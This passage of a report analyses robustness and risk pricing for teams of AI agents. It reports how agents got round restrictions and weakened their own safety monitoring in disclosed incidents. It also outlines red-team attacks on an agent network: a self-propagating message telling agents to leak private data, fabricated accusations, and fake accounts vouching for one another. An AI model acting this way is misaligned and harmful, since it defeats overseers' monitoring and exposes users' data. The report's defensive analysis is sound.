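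| Architecture | Original prompts | Stressed prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% |
| Hierarchy | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% |
| Team with an adaptive controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% |

The ensemble had the highest score on the original prompts and the lowest on the stressed ones, while the single agent did best under stress. A tradeoff would produce this pattern, but the differences are only 1 to 2 points, and none of the architectures was a tuned version of another. The ensemble also made four model calls while the single agent made one, so the extra computation did not protect it.

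The study's main statistic, the "Jensen gap", uses the mathematics of convex curves for a different purpose. De la Chica and colleagues used the judge's scores to estimate how much stress each architecture had effectively experienced, then compared the spread of these estimates with the spread of the stress they had applied. The estimates were more spread out than the applied stress for all five architectures. They interpret this as information from which a future system could learn, and they do not claim that any architecture benefited from stress. But random variation in the scores could also widen the spread of the estimates, so a positive gap doesn't show whether an architecture is fragile.

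### Attacking the network as a whole

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with over 100 agents, each of which acted for a person. The agents could post in a forum, send messages, trade, and vote on one another's posts. Several attacks worked by exploiting the agents' interactions:

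- **A message that spread itself.** It told each recipient to reveal private data and pass the instructions on. It reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for over 12 minutes.
- **A false accusation.** The attacker got one agent to post it and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence.
- **False confirmation.** Three fake accounts vouched for one another. Many agents that tried to verify a request asked these accounts and then disclosed information.

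In the last attack, the agents' own safeguard failed because their check of the request gave the wrong answer. A tester who examined one agent at a time could have concluded that each agent verified requests properly. However, a few agents adopted cautious habits that limited how far attacks spread.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues, contrasts models that resisted attacks in earlier tests with models that struggled in networks. The contrast is suggestive, but the models and attacks differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to instructions hidden in messages in an earlier marketplace simulation, while the network results are for GPT models. A controlled test would expose the same model to the same attack alone and in a network. The follow-up also reports that the message spread through more than 100 agents, whereas the original account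 mentions six.

The follow-up's own experiment provides better evidence about unforeseen hazards. A program used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 unusual bargaining strategies, which a buying agent tried on a selling agent. In one, the buyer claimed its payment software was mathematically unable to pay more than a very low price. Familiar pressure tactics mostly failed, but the unusual strategies sometimes persuaded the seller to accept less than the goods were worth to it. This happened in 0.2% of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% with GPT-5 and 17.1% with the small model Qwen3-4B.

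GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without a loss before the odd strategies were introduced. By the rule of three, its loss rate in such negotiations was probably below 0.3%. Its loss rate against the odd strategies was 0.5%, which is consistent with that bound because the bound covered only ordinary bargaining. The experiment used pairs of agents, so it does not show whether a network would do worse.

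### Watching for cascades while the team works

Testing will miss some weaknesses, so developers can also monitor a team of agents while it is in use. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov et al., 2026) presents a monitor that tracks influence between agents. After each turn, the monitor estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the other's own past predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tools and task execution.

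The monitor combines these estimates into a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It flags a possible cascade when total influence grows and the second value gets closer to the first, a sign that separate routes of influence are reinforcing each other. It raises an alarm if the change is abrupt, spreads across several channels or persists.

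Venkatesh and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that 5% of harmless runs caused a false alarm. The monitor then caught 86.8% of attacks on teams built with the AutoGen framework, and it caught 79.2% within five turns. The best competing method that worked during a run caught 64.5%. A language model that read the complete record afterward caught 71.3%, but only after the attacks could no longer be stopped. For debate teams, the paper gives an overall figure of 84.2%, but its results for each kind of attack are between 72% and 76%, so the overall figure is probably too high.

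A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when cascades are rare. Attacks made up 77% of the test scenarios, but suppose that only one run in 1,000 contains a cascade. In a million runs, the monitor would catch 868 of the 1,000 cascades and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 59 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09%. The experiments included 676 harmless runs, too few to establish such a low rate. Even if none of them had raised a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.44%, by the rule of three.

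False alarms matter less if the response disrupts little, such as a short pause while another model reviews the work. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the damage a missed cascade would do.

After an alarm, knowing the system's topology can help find the cause. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 851 recorded runs and found that typical failures depend on the topology. Chains tended to lose information between agents, while teams with a hub tended to check their work poorly. Telling a small model the topology raised its diagnostic score from 0.17 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The best model reached only 0.40, so automatic diagnosis can suggest where to look but often names the wrong kind of failure.

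### What each method can and cannot find

Of these methods, only the comparison with an untuned team tests whether tuning caused a weakness, but a developer can apply most of the others to both teams. If the forecast worst case gets worse after tuning, or a straight harm curve becomes convex, that is evidence of a tradeoff. The methods also miss different weaknesses. For example, a monitor that tracks influence would probably miss an error that all the agents make independently because they share a model, while a test with forged letterheads could reveal it before release.

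| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test runs | Failures more frequent than about 3 in n runs | Rarer failures, and hazards absent from the test |
| Tuned-against-untuned test | Fragility that tuning caused, for the chosen flaws and hazards | Hazards that nobody chose, and very rare large losses |
| Extreme-value forecast | Rare failures that resemble near misses in the test | Failures from a kind of input absent from the test |
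| Replay of real work | Fairly common failures under realistic conditions | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Convexity check | Accelerating harm within the tested range | Thresholds outside that range |
| Network red-teaming | Attacks that exploit interactions, including some unforeseen ones | How often such failures will occur in ordinary use |
| Live cascade monitor | Influence that is spreading through the team | Shared errors, and single actions that do harm at once |

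## How to price the tradeoff

A developer who finds a hidden weakness in a team of agents still has to decide whether it is worth fixing. Checks, spare capacity, a more diverse set of models, and limits on what agents may do can make the team more robust, but they can also reduce accuracy, add delay or raise costs. In the model forest, guarding against the largest fires lowered the yield by as little as 0.4 percentage points. For agents, the measured sacrifice ranges from almost nothing to many times the resources that the work itself requires.

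### What protection costs

Checks in which models reconsider an answer can be very expensive. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds, including having a model revise its own answer and having two models debate. A single check multiplied the delay by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. The more expensive checks were not always better, and some lowered accuracy.

Checking only the steps where errors matter most uses fewer resources than checking every step. Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows and found that faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most sensitive. Their system checks steps in this order, picks a suitable check for each, and lets later steps proceed while a check is running. It raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared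 with no checks. However, the ranking depends on average accuracy, so it would give low priority to a step that rarely fails but causes a huge loss when it does.

Where simple rules can do the checking, they cost far less than a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that checking citations with a language model costs about 100 times as much as using rule-based tools, and that one rule-based tool did about as well as a model. The lightweight check in *AgentLoop* (2026) took at most 3.61% of the total time per request.

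The overhead of a safeguard also depends on whether all completed tasks count as results or only those completed without breaking rules. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, using two small open models. With a planning step and a check of every action added, the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (word fragments), and the share of tasks completed barely changed. But many of those completions broke the company's rules, for example by inventing a customer's identity. With one model on the airline tasks, the agents completed 1 of 150 tasks without a violation before the additions and 7 of 150 afterward. Tokens per safe completion therefore fell from about 8.7 million to 2.8 million, although each task used more than twice as many. Seven successes are too few to make this ratio reliable, and a company would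 probably not deploy either version.

Defenses that provide similar protection can have very different prices. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, introduce a system that gives each workflow a budget of risk and blocks any step that might exceed what is left. They compared it with other defenses on a benchmark of attacks against agents. These are some of the results for GPT-5.2:

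| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| AgentSentinel | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Risk budget | 1.4% | 76.4% |

GuardAgent and the risk budget stopped about the same share of attacks, but GuardAgent reduced utility by 27 points, compared with half a point for the risk budget. The risk budget also uses more computation, because the system generates several possible outputs at each step to estimate the danger.

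The tradeoff is less predictable for spare capacity and diversity. An extra copy of a model costs as much to run as the first but provides less protection than you would expect for the price, because the copies do not fail independently, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also notes. A different model may provide more protection, but it lowers accuracy somewhat if it is weaker.

### When dropping a safeguard pays

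Suppose that the invoice team's reviewer costs $0.10 per invoice and prevents a failure that would cost $10 million. Dropping the reviewer pays only if the saving is larger than the increase in expected losses. If S is the saving per run and L is the loss per failure, the break-even increase in the failure rate is:

**S/L = $0.10/$10,000,000 = 1 in 100 million**

By the rule of three, the developers would need about 300 million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate without the reviewer is below 1 in 100 million. At a million invoices a year, that would take 300 years. If each test run cost $0.50, the test would cost $150 million, or 1,500 years of the savings from removing the reviewer.

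Developers can get evidence for keeping the reviewer much sooner. They can keep it running and record each serious error it stops that nothing else would have stopped. If it stops even one $10 million error in the first 5 million runs, they can be about 95% confident that it is worth its cost, but if it stops none, they have learned little.

A cap on the possible loss makes the calculation easier. Suppose the company's bank refuses to send more than $50,000 a day to accounts the company has not paid before, unless a person approves. If a misdirected payment can then cost at most $50,000, the break-even increase rises to 1 in 500,000, and 1.5 million clean runs would justify dropping the reviewer. A few attempted payments can show whether the cap works, because the bank applies an exact rule regardless of what the agents do.

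A cap also makes the expected loss less sensitive to guesses about the tail. Suppose every failure costs at least $1,000 and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is (1,000/x)^a. A developer with 20 recorded failures could easily be unsure whether a is 1.1 or 1.5.

| Average cost of a failure | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Losses capped at $100,000 | $2,800 | $4,700 |

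Without a cap, the two estimates differ by a factor of almost four. With one, they differ by a factor of less than two.

Caps also cost money. If one invoice in 50 needs approval and each approval costs $3, the cap costs an average of $0.06 per invoice. A cap also covers only some losses. A limit on payments doesn't prevent leaks of customer records, and a daily limit still lets the loss grow each day until someone notices.

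### Scores that count the tail

A developer can also change the score used in tuning. Value at risk is the loss that a system exceeds in no more than a chosen share of cases, such as 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst cases:

**CVaR at 5% = average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes**

For example, suppose two versions of the invoice team have these losses over 100 typical weeks:

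| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 99 weeks at $1,000 | 95 weeks at $3,500 |
| Bad weeks | 1 week at $200,000 | 5 weeks at $10,000 |
| Average loss | $2,990 | $3,825 |
| Value at risk at 5% | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| CVaR at 5% | $40,800 | $10,000 |

Version A does better on the average and on value at risk, which doesn't measure how bad the worst week is, but Version B does better on CVaR. Choosing B costs $835 a week.

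*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how this change affects an automated search. A language model wrote and revised rules for computer systems, much as AFlow rewrites workflows. In one task, requests arrived one at a time, and the rule determined which to admit to a group with limited space. The researchers compared each new rule with the existing first-come, first-served rule on the same streams of requests. They ran five searches for each kind of score and tested the resulting rules on later data.

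| Score used in the search | Average improvement | Streams handled worse than before | Change on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average, with harder training cases | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| CVaR | 12.3% | Less than 0.01% | 6.0% better |

The rules tuned for the average turned away low-value requests to keep space for better ones. This worked on long streams but left space unused on short ones. The rules tuned for CVaR limited how long they waited for better requests. Adding harder cases did not help while the score was still an average, because large gains on long streams outweighed the losses.

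In this task, tuning for CVaR instead of the average reduced average improvement by 17.5 points. But in the other two tasks, placing servers and packing virtual machines, the rules tuned for CVaR also had better averages than those tuned for the average. A developer therefore has to measure the tradeoff for each task.

Other researchers have applied tail measures to parts of the problem. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR to train single models. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) choose among sequences of agents by dividing a risk allowance among the agents in each sequence. If each of two agents exceeds a given loss at most 0.5% of the time, there is at most a 1% chance that either does, even if their failures are related. They tested the method on agents that control objects in game-like environments, not on language models.

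Pan and colleagues apply a tail measure while agents are working, not during tuning. When they replaced it with an average, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 45% to 79%, slightly above the 77% with no defense. The size of the budget may explain part of this rise, since an average is lower than a tail measure of the same risks and an unchanged budget would have let more steps through.

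No one seems to have published a search that tunes a whole team of language-model agents for CVaR. AFlow could do it by recording the dollar loss in each test run and ranking workflows by their average loss in the worst 5% of runs. With 100 runs per workflow, though, each average would rest on only five results, so luck would strongly affect the ranking.

CVaR measured in a test also leaves out any failure that never occurs in that test. A $10 million loss that happens once in 100 million runs should add $0.10 to the average loss per run and $2 to CVaR at 5%. In a test of 10,000 runs, it would almost certainly add nothing to either.

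### Planning for a chosen number of failures

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gives a way to adjust protection without a full probability distribution. The method assumes that each uncertain quantity varies within a known range. The designer chooses a number Γ (gamma) and looks for the best plan that still works if any Γ of the quantities take their worst values at once. Setting Γ to zero gives ordinary optimization, and setting it to the total number of quantities gives full protection against the worst case.

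Suppose ten workers each process 100 invoices an hour but sometimes slow down to 60. The company wants to promise its suppliers a minimum speed.

| Slow workers allowed for (Γ) | Speed the company can promise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 invoices an hour |
| 2 | 920 |
| 10 | 600 |

If each worker is slow 5% of the time, independently of the others, more than two of the ten are slow only about 1.2% of the time. Planning for two slow workers therefore gives most of the protection of planning for ten, with a fifth of the allowance for slowdowns. But if all ten run on one model and slow down together, the system misses the promised 920 every time they do.

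To tune an agent team this way, a search would score each design by its worst result when any Γ of its agents are faulty. A team of ten agents would need ten tests for Γ = 1 and 45 for Γ = 2, plus one without faults. G-Designer, which trained with one agent under attack, came close to the Γ = 1 case. But no published study seems to treat Γ as an adjustable setting for a team of language-model agents.

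*A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) describes a related method for designing aircraft wings that must meet their requirements in most of a set of scenarios. The designer decides how many scenarios the wing may fail, and the program picks which ones. A wing designed with 50 scenarios had no failures in 10,000 simulated tests. For agents, letting a program pick the exceptions could be dangerous, because the hardest scenarios to satisfy might include the most harmful ones. The paper also includes a version that accounts for the losses in the abandoned scenarios.

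### What insurers cover and charge

An insurance premium puts a market price on rare losses, but insurers are still deciding whether to cover losses from AI at all. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many of these losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how, in January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can generate text, images or code.

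Lyons gives a reason that resembles a common-cause failure. A badly adjusted AI inspection system can approve an entire production run of faulty goods, so one error can lead to thousands of claims. Such losses can also affect many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies for $10 million each, and each has a 2% chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects two claims a year and will almost never face more than eight. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from a fault in a model that all 100 use, the insurer still expects two claims a year, but about once in 500 years it owes $1 billion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise warns that reliance on a few model providers could produce correlated losses.

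It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports growing interest in exclusions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has called for a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

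Cyber insurance fills only part of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that an insurance program with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It might pay nothing if a company's own agent deletes records using a valid password, because many policies pay only when an intruder is involved.

Several firms now sell dedicated AI policies. Munich Re has offered a guarantee since 2018 that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organization, including cover for autonomous agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a November launch aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. GovAI argues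 that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

Public information about premiums is scarce. AgentInsured, an unsigned market guide, says that no standard rates exist and gives what it calls an illustrative range, in the low to middle six figures a year for at least €15 million of cover. A premium of €300,000 for €15 million of cover would be 2% of the limit, or €0.30 per invoice for a company that processes a million invoices a year. If the policy paid only for total losses and the insurer had no expenses or profit, that premium would correspond to one total loss in 50 million invoices. Real premiums also cover smaller losses, expenses and the insurer's uncertainty, so it is hard to infer the true probability of a catastrophe from them.

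### What the loss record contains

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims, but the record for agents is short and incomplete. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. The survey figure doesn't measure the size of those losses or how many involved agents. Some insurers use tests instead of claims records. Armilla AI, for example, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership.

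AI companies disclosed more incidents in October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction, and calls the impact minimal.

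These disclosures help identify what can go wrong, but an insurer cannot calculate a premium from them. The insurer would need to know how many runs could have failed and how much each failure cost. Companies also choose which incidents to publish and may miss some.

Very few public cases clearly involve agents influencing one another. They include the swarm that hacked another company, the agents that pressured an open-source maintainer, and the fake proofs that spread among Google DeepMind's agents. The published accounts of OpenAI's monitoring failures and Anthropic's website incidents do not attribute them to errors passing between agents.

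### Who should bear the loss

A developer who does not bear the full loss will buy too little robustness. Suppose the $0.10 reviewer prevents one $10 million failure in every 20 million runs. It saves $0.50 per run on average, so it is worth having. But if the developer's contract limits its liability to $1 million, the reviewer saves the developer only $0.05 per run. The developer then gains by dropping the reviewer, and the developer's customers or other people bear the rest of the loss.

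Legal liability for the full damage would remove this incentive. It would also leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, who usually knows the system best. But a company with $1 million in assets cannot pay $10 million in damages. It may also be hard to establish who is responsible. Insurance Business notes that a company may blame the developer of an agent, while the developer may say the company set it up incorrectly. Dividing the blame will be even harder when several companies' agents contribute to a cascade.

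Mandatory insurance would ensure that some money is available for victims, and it could reward safer designs before anything goes wrong. Fortune (2025) describes how AIUC, an insurance startup, combines a safety standard and independent audits with premiums that depend on how safe an agent is. This works only if the insurer can tell a fragile team of agents from a robust one. Otherwise, safe and unsafe developers pay the same premium, and an insured developer may take less care. Developers could also tune their agents to pass the audit, making it another score that leaves out unplanned hazards. If the law required cover that insurers refuse to sell, it would in effect ban some uses of agents unless the government provided the insurance.

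A capital-style charge would require companies to set money aside in proportion to the damage their agents could do, much as the most important banks must hold extra capital. A regulator could set the charge without estimating how likely a failure is. If the rate were 8% and a company's agents could spend up to $10 million without approval, the company would have to hold $800,000. Lowering the limit to $1 million would reduce this to $80,000, so the charge would encourage companies to cap their losses.

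A charge based on exposure would treat a carefully checked team and a careless one alike. Holding money in reserve also has a cost, which small companies may find harder to bear. Exposure is easy to measure for payments but much harder for leaked records or damaged software. Charging each company separately would also leave out the risk created when thousands of them rely on the same model. To include that risk, regulators would need to know which models companies use and how often those models fail on the same inputs.
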